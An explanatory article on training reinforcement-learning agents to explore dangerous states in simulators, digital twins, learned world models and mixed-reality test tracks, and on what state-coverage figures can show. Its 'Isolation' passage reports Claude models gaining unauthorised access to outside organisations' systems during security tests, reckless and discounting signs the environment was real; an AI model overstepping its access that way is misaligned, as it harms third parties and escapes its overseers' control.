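# Training agents in virtual environments to explore dangerous states, and what state coverage shows

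## Why agents explore in virtual environments first

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. Errors in a vehicle or a factory can injure people and wreck equipment, so developers often let the program make its early mistakes in a virtual environment, which is any computed world in which it can act. The environment can also record every situation the program meets, and developers can use that record to calculate *state coverage*, the share of a defined set of situations that the program has visited. It is an open question how much a coverage figure should count in deciding whether the machine may run in the real world.

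### The learning loop

The *agent* is the program that learns. *A Reference Architecture of Reinforcement Learning Frameworks* (Liu and David, 2026), a study of 18 software packages for training agents, describes the standard loop. The agent observes the current *state* and selects an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. A state is a description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment, detailed enough to predict what can happen next, and the *state space* is the set of all states that could occur. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions, now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over a run, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward at the start, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count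 for less.

Four numbers could describe the state of an automated forklift in a warehouse: its speed, its distance to the nearest obstacle, the weight of its load and the grip of the floor. Its actions are throttle, brake and steering. Safety regulators look at much the same variables. OSHA (2004), the US workplace safety agency, considers the load, stopping distance, floor surface and pedestrian traffic, among other factors, rather than setting a specific speed limit for forklifts. A Washington State safety rule requires drivers to travel slowly enough to stop safely and to slow down on wet floors.

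A little physics shows why these variables belong together. If tyre grip alone limits braking, a vehicle needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop, where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyre and floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 4 metres per second on a dry floor, with μ at an illustrative 0.6, that comes to 1.4 metres. On a wet floor with μ at 0.2 it comes to 4.1 metres. Load does not appear in the formula, but the pallet sits out in front of the wheels, and hard braking can tip the truck forward or throw the load off, so a heavily loaded truck has to brake more gently still. The dangerous states are therefore combinations: high speed, a heavy load and a wet floor, with a rack three metres ahead. Any one of those on its own is an ordinary working day. (The four numbers leave a good deal out, such as fork height, steering angle and anyone on foot, so strictly they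 fall short of a full state.)

Oishi, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-Based Forklift Learning System Enabling Zero-Shot Sim2Real Without Real-World Data*, trained a policy at Toyota's research laboratory to drive a forklift up to a pallet, using only simulated experience. The agent received two camera images, its own velocity and its previous throttle and steering commands, but not the full state. It gained reward for following a smooth path and getting the forks to the pallet, and lost reward for nudging the pallet, speeding, jerking the controls, or freezing at the starting point. On a physical forklift at 1/14 scale, the policy succeeded in six of ten trials. The researchers left the full-size forklift to future work because the first physical test of a large machine is risky even after its developers have checked its safety digitally.

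### Exploration rules have no term for harm

An agent can learn what an action is worth only if it or someone else has tried that action. It therefore has to divide its time between *exploiting*, or taking the action that looks best so far, and *exploring*, or taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. Under the simplest common rule, *epsilon-greedy*, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that looks best. The Toyota forklift made 15 control decisions a second. With ε at 0.1, an epsilon-greedy truck deciding at that rate would make a random move three times every two seconds, or about 43,000 times in an eight-hour shift, whether or not somebody was standing in the aisle.

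Less crude rules have the same blind spot. One that appears in *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + C·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a)).

Here Q(s,a) is the agent's current estimate of what action a is worth in state s, N(s) is the number of times it has visited that state, N(s,a) is the number of times it has tried that action there, and C is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried in that state. If the forklift has rarely tried full throttle towards a rack on a wet floor, full throttle gets a large bonus. Only Q can reflect harm, and if the agent learns only from its own experience, Q reflects the harm only after the collision. The counts N(s) can also be used to calculate state coverage.

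Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that epsilon-greedy and R-max, a rule that treats unexplored actions optimistically, "make no attempt to avoid" dangerous situations. They suspected that more sophisticated exploration could be worse, since an agent that follows a bad plan coherently for a long time may do more damage than one that acts at random.

A robot can fail thousands of times while it learns. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) counted falls while simulated robots learned to walk. A simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog, fell about 17,500 times on average over 16 million steps of training. It was trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm also used for the Toyota forklift. The simulator only has to be reset after each fall, but on hardware any one of them might break the robot or hurt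 a bystander.

An agent that avoids danger while it learns may not find out which states are unsafe. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) tested this in a navigation task, set in a flat space that contained a trap. Under the comparison methods, agents seldom entered unsafe states during training, so they never learned about them and frequently crashed after deployment. The paper's own method learned to recognise every unsafe state in the test without visiting any, by having a user judge hypothetical behaviour. An agent therefore doesn't always have to visit unsafe states to learn about them, but it does need some source of information. With the Toyota penalty for moving the pallet, for example, an agent learns nothing until it has moved a pallet.

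### The 2016 proposal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists "simulated exploration" among several remedies for unsafe exploration. An agent that does more of its exploring in simulation has fewer chances to cause a catastrophe. It might also learn about danger there and then explore more conservatively in the physical world. Training robots in simulators was already common in 2016, and Amodei and colleagues thought developers could easily add simulation designed around exploration to their existing work.

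They also cautioned that it "will probably always be necessary to do some real-world exploration", because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They hoped to reduce physical exploration and to have the agent better informed before it began.

An obvious alternative is to hard-code safe behavior. A programmer can make a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, or cap the forklift's speed. Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. It works less well as the task gets more complicated. Even a simple speed cap has a drawback, since one low enough for a heavy load on a wet floor makes the forklift needlessly slow in easier conditions.

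Their other suggestions included learning from expert demonstrations, letting the agent explore only where it can recover from every mistake ("bounded exploration"), and having a person check risky actions, though the agent might act too often or too fast for a person to keep up. Daneshmand and colleagues tested a method related to bounded exploration, in which a separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. Falls on the simulated Go1 dropped from about 17,500 to about 830, which is still a lot for an expensive machine, and the method requires a recovery controller that already works. Learning from existing recordings avoids new falls, but the same researchers point out that collecting the recordings involved failures too, and that the quality of the recordings limits how good the agent can become.

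Simulation therefore still comes first. *SLAC* (2025) describes a method close to the 2016 proposal. Before a robot learns its task on real hardware, it trains in simulation with penalties for large or abrupt actions, collisions and excessive force, so that it starts with some habits that protect it from irreversible damage. *Absolutist AI* (2023), a paper on safe AI design, calls training in such a sandbox the most straightforward solution to safe exploration. It also acknowledges that however good the training, some policies that succeed in the sandbox will fail outside it, and a few of those failures could be extremely harmful.

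### The 2019 argument

Espinosa Leal, Westerlund and Chapman (2019) made a similar case for factories and warehouses in *Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning*. Their argument takes up two sentences in a discussion of data augmentation, which means enlarging a data set with altered copies of its contents. Flipping pictures or adding noise does little for a reinforcement learning agent, because the agent needs whole scenarios that unfold over time. A *generative model*, a neural network that produces new examples resembling its training data, could supply those scenarios. Combined with extended reality, it could also address the exploration problem, since some physical states are too costly and dangerous to explore. They added a new point, that the developer would be able to understand which states the agent had "visited and trained upon" and its ability to generalise,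 meaning to cope with situations it has not met. For the forklift, a generator would invent wet aisles, blind corners and overweight pallets, the agent would drive through them, and the developer would then have a record of which combinations it had met.

*Extended reality*, or XR, ordinarily covers virtual reality, which replaces what a person sees, augmented reality, which lays computed objects over a view of the physical world, and mixed reality, which lets physical and computed objects interact. Espinosa Leal and colleagues give this definition but use the term more broadly. They count a *digital twin*, a simulation of a particular machine or plant that is kept in step with the original by data, as extended reality, and they draw on video games and simulators as sources of synthetic experience. By their usage, a simulated factory that no person ever sees would qualify. *User-Centric Evaluation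 Methods for Digital Twin Applications in Extended Reality* (2025) instead treats digital twins and XR as two technologies that designers can combine. The choice of term matters little for exploration, which needs an environment where the agent's mistakes do no physical harm and events are logged for the developer.

The 2019 paper is a literature review with a design proposal and contains no experiment. Its key passage had already appeared, almost word for word, in *Reinforcement learning for extended reality*, a conference paper that the same three people, Espinosa Leal, Chapman and Westerlund, published earlier in 2019. The conference paper cites web pages they had consulted in June 2018. Its applications are self-driving machines and robotic surgery, while the later paper covers industrial management. In the introduction to the conference paper, they promise an "experimental study", but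 that paper also goes no further than a design.

Espinosa-Leal, Chapman and Westerlund (2020) added an initial prototype in a journal version published that December. The prototype uses two epsilon-greedy algorithms to solve a *multi-armed bandit* problem, the mathematical version of a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In the standard form of that problem, the agent chooses among the same levers again and again, and its choices never change its situation. There is only one state, so the agent has no other states to explore, dangerous or safe. The idea may well be right, but none of the three papers tests it, so the evidence has to come from other work.

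That evidence has to be relevant to three separate claims: that exploration becomes safe, that developers can see which states the agent visited, and that they can judge how well it generalises.

The claim about safety is the easiest to accept, because a simulated collision hurts nobody. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines its field as covering safety during learning, deployment, or both, and simulation protects people only during the learning that happens inside it. Any exploring the physical forklift still has to do, and everything the finished policy does on a real floor, is as dangerous as before unless the training taught the agent something true about real dangers.

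Recording the visited states also looks feasible, since a simulator that models the forklift has to compute speed, distance, load and grip at every step and can write them to a file. But an agent can visit a state without usefully training on it. In the method that Daneshmand and colleagues propose, the main policy update leaves out every step at which the recovery controller was active, and a separate term copies the controller's actions only from recoveries that succeeded. A list of visited states would still include the failed recoveries, which neither the update nor the separate term uses.

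The ability to generalise is the hardest thing to judge from a record of visited states. Espinosa Leal and colleagues refer only to the ability to generalise "in the extended reality environment". An agent might cope well with simulated aisles it has never seen and still fail in a physical one because of the *reality gap*, the differences between a virtual environment and the physical one it represents. *The Open Ant* (2026), which presents a robot for learning directly on hardware, describes a behaviour that earned high reward in simulation but that the physical robot could not reproduce. A log of that simulation would have marked every state in the behaviour as visited, despite the failure on the physical robot.

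## Kinds of virtual environment and the dangerous states they can reproduce

How much a developer can learn from a log of visited states depends on the kind of environment that produced it. A physics simulator can log speed and grip because it uses them in its calculations. A neural network that generates video outputs images, and a developer can't measure a floor's grip precisely from an image. Digital twins and mixed-reality set-ups, which place a physical machine among virtual objects, fall between these two. The four kinds also differ in the dangers they can reproduce.

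### Physics simulators

A physics simulator represents a scene as a list of numbers (positions, speeds, masses, coefficients of friction) and uses equations to update the scene in small time steps. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Liu and David, 2026) divides a training environment into three parts. The simulator computes what happens, a core runs the learning loop with the agent, and an adapter translates between the agent's terms and the simulator's. If the forklift agent chose half throttle, the adapter might convert that into a torque on the drive wheels. The simulator would move the truck forward by a fifteenth of a second, and the core would return two new camera images, the truck's speed and a score. The agent receives only those outputs, but the developer can read every number in the simulated scene.

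In one small example, a fire engine has to cross a four-by-four grid to the opposite corner, moving one tile at a time. Four of the 16 tiles are burning, and driving onto one ends the run and loses 1 point. Reaching the far corner earns 10 points, the first visit to a water tile earns 1, and each step on vegetation loses 0.1. The engine has 16 possible positions, and because the water reward is given only once, the state also has to include whether the engine has already collected it. That makes at most 32 states, few enough for a developer to check easily whether the agent has driven into every fire. The designer chooses the penalty for driving into a fire. Here it equals the penalty for ten steps on vegetation, and the engine also loses the chance to reach the goal.

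Because the scene is a list, a developer can also edit it. Agents trained in a single fixed environment tend to memorise it, so Liu and David wrote a tool that generates families of grids by changing tiles, for instance from burning to road.

Much larger simulators work on the same principle. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, as the main environment for *closed-loop* tests, in which the agent's actions change what it meets next. NVIDIA's Isaac Lab is an open-source framework for training robots. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that its latest version works closely with a physics engine called Newton and can model cables, cloth and robotic hands with many joints. NVIDIA's demonstration shows a strawberry deforming under a robot's grip.

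This kind of environment can only produce dangerous states whose physics the programmers put in, and even those may be inaccurate. If a simulator treats every object as rigid, the agent can never crush the strawberry, however long it explores. Likewise, in a warehouse simulator with rigid pallets, the forklift agent will never encounter a load that sags or shrink-wrap that tears on the corner of a rack.

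### Reset, replay and parallel copies

A simulated forklift can start in a dangerous state that a physical forklift would reach only if somebody drove it there. For example, the programmer can set the speed to 4 metres per second, make the floor wet, add a full load and put a rack three metres ahead before starting the simulation.

The programmer can then run the same moment again with a different action. With friction at 0.2, full braking from that state still ends in the rack, at about 2 metres per second. Steering away might clear the rack or might tip the truck over, and a second run from the same instant would settle which. A third run could begin one second earlier, with the rack seven metres off, and there the brakes stop the truck with almost three metres to spare. An agent trained this way can compare actions in one and the same state. Physical trials only approximate that comparison,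 because nobody can put a truck, its load and a puddle back exactly as they were. (Even in software the replay is exact only if the program restores everything that affects the outcome, including the random number generator and any memory the agent carries from step to step.)

Developers can also run many copies at once. Docca describes how Isaac Lab trains thousands of simulated robots in parallel. A thousand virtual forklifts, each making 15 decisions a second, would make 54 million decisions in an hour, and each could drive on a slightly different floor.

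None of these failures causes physical damage, so researchers can study crashes that would be expensive with real cars. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles. Each run ended with a crash or a completed lap, and then the simulator reset. Over about 3,500 runs on several cloud machines, the software had head-on, sideswipe, angle and rear-end collisions. The researchers estimated its crash rate at about three per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times that of an average human driver.

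The same runs exposed a fault that nobody was looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, the software replanned its path and then got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a test with a few staged encounters could easily have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault to Autoware's developers, who fixed it.

### Digital twins

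A digital twin can give the agent the same kinds of observation as any other simulator, but it has the advantage of reproducing the dangers of a specific real place. A twin of a particular warehouse would include the blind corner at the end of aisle six and, if someone measures them, the worn brakes on the warehouse's truck.

The data link that keeps the twin matched to the physical truck also prevents exploration, because incoming data overwrite the twin's state and the simulated truck can go only where the physical truck goes. To explore, a developer has to copy the current state, cut the link and let the agent act in the copy. The copy then works as an ordinary simulator that starts from an unusually accurate state.

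Some virtual twins can't simulate alternative actions by themselves. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles*, gave each small wheeled robot in a Boston University laboratory a twin in CARLA. They switched off the twin's own physics and had the software continually move it to match the robot's position. The twin logs the robot's position, speed and heading, which provides a good record of visited states. But with its physics off, it can't compute what would have happened if the robot had, for example, turned left.

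Developers can read every variable in a twin's state exactly, because the variables are all stored in the computer. But those variables only estimate the state of the physical machine, and they cover only what somebody chose to measure. In the Boston laboratory, motion-capture cameras supplied the robots' positions. A warehouse twin without a moisture sensor would show a dry floor even when the real floor was wet.

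### Learned world models

A *world model* replaces the hand-written equations with a neural network. Developers train the network, largely on recorded video, to predict what an agent will observe after each action. They then use its predictions as the environment, so the agent receives generated images and sometimes other generated sensor readings.

*HelloWorld* (2026) describes the loop for driving. An action model called Alpamayo 1.5 receives the latest generated camera views and predicts the car's path over the next short interval. The world model takes that path, the views so far and the available information about the scene, and generates the next set of views. These go back to Alpamayo, and the loop repeats. After a few rounds, both networks are working outside anything in the original recording, because the action model predicts paths from generated views and the world model builds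 on its own earlier output.

Carmakers already use such loops. Xiaomi feeds generated scenes to its own driving system for closed-loop tests, according to *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026). The generated images must suit the car as well as look convincing. *ZYT-World* (2026) specifies that the number of cameras, their calibration and their resolution should match the production vehicle, because the driving policy receives any difference as a perception error. *Apollo World* (2026) adds that if the generated camera and laser data disagree, the driving system may perceive something different and decide differently, for example by braking for an obstacle that appears only because of the mismatch.

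General-purpose world models offer a much wider choice of scenes. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) introduced *Genie 3*, a Google DeepMind model that turns a text prompt into a world a user can move around in at 24 frames a second. A further prompt can change the weather or add an object while the world is running. They also placed an existing agent, SIMA, in generated worlds and gave it goals to reach. The worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the launch of Genie 3's successor in October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* supports only around a minute of continuous interaction.

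A one-minute simulation is long enough to show a forklift hitting a rack, but too short to show a battery overheating over a shift or a stack leaning further with every pallet. Within that limit, a world model can depict almost any danger that someone can describe, including ones for which no programmer has written equations. The depicted danger is much less certain to behave like the physical one. For example, both Genie models still have trouble simulating interactions between several independent agents, which make up most of what happens at a junction.

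### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo announced the best-known simulation model for driving, which it built on Genie 3. By its own account, its driving system had by then covered nearly 200 million miles on roads without a human driver and billions in simulation. Waymo argued that most driving companies train their simulation models only on what their own cars have recorded, whereas Genie 3 had learned from a very large and varied collection of videos and could depict situations Waymo's cars had never encountered.

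Ordinary video has no measured depth. Waymo's cars also carry *lidar*, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so the company trained the model further to produce lidar data in the form its hardware uses. For each scene, the model generates both camera and lidar data.

Waymo describes three ways for an engineer to control a scene. With *driving action control*, the engineer changes what the car does, and the model generates what its sensors would have recorded. For example, the engineer can use a recorded drive in which the car gave way to ask whether it could have gone ahead safely. *Scene layout control* sets the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users. *Language control* uses written instructions to change noon to night, add fog or generate an entire scene. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar data.

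Driving action control is a form of replay in which the car can take a different route from the recorded one. Older methods reconstruct the recorded scene in three dimensions, and their images break down when the new route strays too far from the original, because no camera captured the missing views. Waymo's model generates those views, so the images stay realistic. But if the car originally stopped behind a parked van and now drives past it, whatever is on the far side of the van is also invented. An engineer's conclusion about whether going ahead would have been safe then depends partly on invented details.

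The published examples range from plausible to absurd. They include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a broken-down truck facing the wrong way across the road, a car ahead with furniture balanced on its roof, a raging fire, a tornado, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Another scene shows furniture floating in standing flood water in a suburban cul-de-sac.

These examples show that the model can generate such scenes. *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* (The Decoder) points out that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with them. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm. The incident makes it less reassuring that Waymo has simulated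 a flood, but it doesn't prove the simulation was useless. The simulated scene was a dead-end street under still water, which is a different problem from a city in a storm, and Waymo has not said what its driving system learned from it.

### Why a generated scene has no list of state variables

In a physics simulator that models water, the variables that describe a flood scene include the water's depth and current, the car's grip and its speed. To measure how much of the range of flood conditions an agent has encountered, a developer can divide each variable into ranges, call each combination of ranges a *cell*, and count the cells the agent has entered. Four variables with ten ranges each give 10,000 cells.

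A viewer can only guess the depth of a generated flood, for example from how far the water comes up a parked car. Parker-Holder and Fruchter explain that Genie 3 creates its worlds frame by frame from the description and the user's actions, without the explicit three-dimensional representation that some other methods need. The network contains numbers that determine the next frame, but none is labelled "depth". The flood may not even have a definite depth, since the water could reach the hubcaps in one frame and the door handles in another.

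A developer could in principle save everything the network used: the prompt, the actions, the earlier frames and the random numbers. That would be enough to run the scene again, but it is a poor basis for counting distinct states. A single colour frame at Genie 3's resolution contains about 2.8 million numbers, and nearly all of them can differ between a frame at dawn and one at dusk that show the same danger. Frames of a wet road and an icy road can also look almost identical, even though the dangers differ.

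A single frame also isn't a state in the sense used so far, because it doesn't contain enough to predict what can happen next. For example, it doesn't show a pedestrian who has walked behind a van, who may be the most important part of the state for a driving agent. In CARLA the hidden pedestrian still has a position and a speed, and will come out on the other side. In a generated world the pedestrian returns only if the network draws one again. Genie 3's visual memory reaches back about a minute, and Google DeepMind lists drifting details and drifting "object permanence" among Genie 4's limitations.

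Developers can partly remedy this by logging what they asked the model to generate. Waymo's scene layout control should make that log fairly detailed for roads, signals and traffic, but developers can't tell from a request for rain how slippery the generated road turned out to be. They can also run a second network over the generated images to estimate distances and speeds, but that network adds its own errors. Any coverage figure for a learned world model therefore depends on variables that the developer chose and then had to estimate, whereas a physics simulator comes with a list of its variables.

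### Mixed reality: a physical car in virtual traffic

A virtual environment can include a real machine instead of a simulated one. IEEE Spectrum traces this approach to *hardware-in-the-loop* simulation, in which engineers connect a real component to a simulated system. In 1999, Ford fed measurements from a running engine into a computer model of a power train. Researchers at Michigan later surrounded a real car with simulated traffic, first at Mcity in June 2017.

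A self-driving test car might have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to encounter enough rare, dangerous situations by chance, as Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) explains. Staging these situations with other cars would put people at risk.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) published the best-known version in *Nature*, as *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They built digital twins of Mcity and a four-kilometre highway loop at another Michigan site, then drove a Lincoln MKZ equipped with an earlier Autoware system around both real sites. The car reported its position by radio, and software placed a matching car in the twin among virtual vehicles, some of which the researchers had trained to make dangerous manoeuvres at chosen moments. The physical car received the virtual vehicles' positions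 by radio, and the researchers also added those vehicles to its front-camera images, adjusting the light to match. The communication delay averaged 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 65 miles per hour travels about a metre.

Here the state consisted of the positions and speeds of the car and the traffic around it. The values for the virtual traffic are exact, while those for the physical car are measured by satellite positioning. Anything else about the physical car, such as the temperature of its brakes, affects what happens but is not recorded unless someone adds a sensor.

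Mixed reality is good for dangers that arise from traffic, because a physical car brakes with real tyres on a real road. It is less useful for dangers in the road itself. Feng and colleagues could add rain, snow or fog to the camera image, but this doesn't make the road slippery. A virtual car also can't damage a physical one, so the test ends at the moment of impact and provides no information about the crash that would follow.

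The Michigan group continued this work in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*. The first version (2025) described a track test with Autoware.Universe in a physical car, and Liu and colleagues published a fuller account in October 2026. In one run, the car, a Lincoln, was crossing a junction on a green light when a virtual car came from the west and ran a red light. The Lincoln slowed but still "collided" with it. The researchers thought a more cautious driver could have avoided the collision, even though the Lincoln had right of way.

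The run simplified the task by giving the software the exact positions of the virtual vehicles, bypassing *perception*, the part of the system that picks out objects from sensor data. The run therefore tested the car's decisions and physical response, but not whether it would have noticed the other car. The platform can also feed the car altered camera images, which would test perception.

For simpler encounters, Liu and colleagues used a dummy car and a dummy child, each on a motorised platform low enough for a vehicle to drive over. A Tesla Model 3 using its own sensors passed all ten tests. Using dummies becomes impractical when a test needs a whole town's traffic, so virtual vehicles are used instead.

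Other laboratories combine physical and virtual elements differently. In the Boston set-up, robots drive on a laboratory floor but receive simulated camera and lidar data of a city street, generated from the positions of their virtual twins. Ahmad and colleagues also let their controller learn while the robots ran, using mathematical constraints intended to keep every robot safe during training. *Multisource human-in-the-loop digital twin testbed for connected and autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a system in which physical vehicles, virtual vehicles and a person in a driving simulator share the same traffic.

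A physical machine lacks most of the conveniences of simulation. Someone has to return the car to the start, it runs in real time, and there is only one of it. Feng and colleagues based their track estimates on about 156 tests at the highway site and 117 at Mcity, compared with millions of runs in simulation. An agent could hardly do its early, error-prone learning this way. A physical car that swerves to avoid a virtual one can also leave the road and hit a tree.

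### Isolation

Virtual exploration is harmless only if the environment is closed off from real systems. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also faulted the models for recklessness and for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. An agent operating a simulated forklift would pose the same problem if its throttle commands reached a real one.

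## Methods for reaching rare and dangerous states

Dangerous states are harmless to enter in a closed simulator, but the simulator doesn't guide the agent to them. Without guidance, an agent can spend millions of steps in a simulated warehouse and log almost nothing but ordinary driving.

### Why random exploration stalls

Suppose an agent has to get through a corridor of 20 steps, and at each step it chooses between an action that moves it forward and one that sends it back to the start. An agent that chooses at random has a (1/2)²⁰ chance of getting through on a given attempt, or about one in a million, and needs about 2.1 million choices on average to reach the end once. At the Toyota forklift's 15 decisions a second, that would take 39 hours.

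Running parallel copies shortens the search, but not enough for a long corridor. A thousand simulated forklifts, deciding at the same rate, would reach the end in a little over two minutes. If the corridor had 40 steps, they would need more than four and a half years.

Many dangerous states can be reached only through a long series of correct actions. Before a forklift agent can learn how a full load behaves at speed on a wet floor, it has to lift a pallet without dropping it, carry it out of the bay, find the wet aisle and accelerate there. Almost any mistake along the way ends the run. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chain of states in which one wrong action ends the episode. A policy that chooses correctly with probability π gets through a chain of H states with probability π^(H−1).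 In the same analysis, the corrections the policy learns from become noisier as the chain gets longer. If training divides its runs equally among several chains, the agent therefore learns the longest one most slowly.

Dangerous states also become harder to study as an agent learns, because it visits them less and less. If an untrained agent crashes in one run out of ten and a trained one in one run out of 10,000, a thousand runs of each will produce about 100 crashes from the untrained agent and most likely none from the trained one.

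Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyzed how this scarcity affects training. A neural network learns by averaging many small corrections, one from each sample of experience. Only a small share ρ of the samples are critical, meaning that they bear on safety. If the corrections from the other samples average out to zero, they add only noise, and replacing them with zeros leaves the expected result unchanged. Under a further assumption about the size of the corrections, this replacement also divides the variance by at least 1/ρ. In Liu and Feng's example, ρ is one in a million, so training on everything would take about a million times as many samples to reach the same precision.

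This removes the noise, but someone still has to collect the rare samples. Crashes alone may not be enough. Liu and Feng point out that training also needs near misses, in which the vehicle avoided the crash, because the network has to learn from successes as well as failures.

### Rewarding novelty

One remedy is to pay the agent for going where it has seldom been. The developer adds a bonus to the ordinary reward r:

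r′ = r + β/√N(s)

N(s) is again the number of visits to state s, and β scales the reward for novelty. With β at 1, this reward is 1 on the first visit to a state, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth.

The textbook rule for choosing actions, described earlier, also contains a bonus for rarity, but it only compares the actions available in the current state. When the bonus is part of the reward, the agent learns to cross familiar states to reach a bonus several steps beyond them, because training raises the total reward over a run. In the corridor, each new position adds some reward, so the agent gets useful feedback at step 12 even if it has never reached step 20.

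Penalties for crashing discourage the agent from exploring dangerous states. If hitting a rack subtracts 10 from the reward and reaching a new state adds 1, the agent will soon avoid racks. A developer who wants data on crashes can train a separate agent to explore without the penalty, then use its experience to train the policy that will drive the truck.

Counting also fails when a state consists of continuous measurements. A forklift never has exactly the same speed, distance and load twice, so N(s) would equal 1 for every state it visited. Developers can count visits to cells instead, or use *random network distillation*, which replaces the count with a prediction error. A target neural network T has fixed random weights, and a predictor network P learns to reproduce T's output on every state the agent visits. The bonus is the error ‖T(s) − P(s)‖², which is small for states like those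 P has trained on and usually large for unfamiliar ones.

A related approach sets a goal for the whole pattern of visits. If d(s) is the share of its time that the agent spends in state s, the *entropy* of its visits is

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log₂ d(s),

summed over all states. Entropy is zero if the agent never leaves one state, and highest if it divides its time equally among all of them. The developer trains the agent to make H as large as possible.

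In the corridor, a random agent spends half its time at the start, a quarter one step in, an eighth two steps in, and so on, which gives an entropy of about 2 bits. An agent that always chooses correctly spends equal time at all 21 positions, which gives an entropy of 4.4 bits. An agent trained only to maximise entropy would therefore learn to walk to the end of the corridor. It could also start learning straight away, because better choices at the early steps spread out its visits even before it reaches the end.

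The same example shows a weakness in state coverage, which doesn't measure how often an agent reaches each state. After 20 million choices, the random agent has almost certainly reached every state, so both agents have 100% coverage. But the random agent has reached the far end about ten times, and the other agent close to a million times.

Neither method distinguishes dangerous states from unusual ones. A warehouse has thousands of unusual but harmless states, such as a truck parked at 40 degrees to the wall of an empty bay with its forks half raised. An agent can earn a lot of novelty reward from these states without ever skidding.

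### Starting in chosen states

A simulator can begin a run from any state, so the developer can start the agent near the end of the corridor. A random agent that starts three steps from the end reaches it one time in eight. A better method is to start the agent one step from the end and move the start back by a step whenever the agent succeeds reliably. This divides a search with million-to-one odds into 20 short stages, each of which the agent begins with even odds of success.

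However, the developer has to choose those starting states, and can only choose dangers that somebody has thought of. Some of the chosen states will be ones that no real truck could get into. Also, if the log contains a thousand skids because an engineer started the truck in a skid a thousand times, it doesn't show how often the policy gets into skids by itself.

From other starting states, the agent cannot avoid failure. The forklift moving at 4 metres per second on a wet floor, with a rack three metres ahead and no room to steer, will crash whatever the policy does. At 3.4 metres per second it could just stop in time. A formula gives the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states in this case, but for a legged robot or an aircraft the boundary is usually unknown.

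So and colleagues designed their method for problems where some starting conditions make failure unavoidable. Choosing starting conditions at random gives the agent too few runs from the rare, difficult ones. An adversary that always picks the worst start could, in their driving example, settle on an extreme snowstorm at high speed, where every policy crashes. All policies then score the same, and the agent learns nothing about milder weather in which it could have driven safely. The researchers instead look for the largest set of starting conditions from which one policy can always avoid failure, and they train that policy at the same time.

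Their method, *Feasibility-Guided Exploration*, relies on an asymmetry in the evidence. A single safe run proves that a condition is survivable, whereas a crash may only mean that the policy is still poor. A neural network learns from both kinds of run to estimate q(θ), the chance that starting condition θ is survivable. Training then draws its starts from a mixture of three distributions:

0.02 × base + 0.88 × explore + 0.10 × rehearse

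Of every 1,000 starts, about 20 come from the base distribution, the developer's original range of conditions. About 880 are exploratory starts, for which the software keeps drawing from the base distribution and discards every condition the network already rates as survivable (q of 0.5 or more). The remaining 100 or so are rehearsals of conditions the agent has survived before but that the software estimates its current policy handles worst.

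One test task shows why such heavy exploration might be necessary, and how many attempts it wastes. An agent falls down a map and has to steer past obstacles. The base distribution starts it in an easy region 90% of the time, an impossible region 9.99% of the time, and a difficult but survivable region 0.01% of the time. Once the network classifies the easy region as survivable, only about one in a thousand of the remaining starts is in the difficult region. Out of 10,000 starts, the mixture then produces about nine difficult ones and nearly 8,800 impossible ones, while the base distribution produces only one difficult one. But after the agent survives a difficult start once, that start can enter the rehearsal list and come up much more often.

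In another task, a one-legged robot has to avoid falling through a gap between two platforms. The method eventually devoted a third of its runs to the gap, and the robot learned to recover from it. With a rival method that chooses starting conditions based on how much several value estimates disagree, the robot never learned to handle the gap. Across their tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, So and colleagues report over 50% more coverage of challenging starting conditions than the best existing method.

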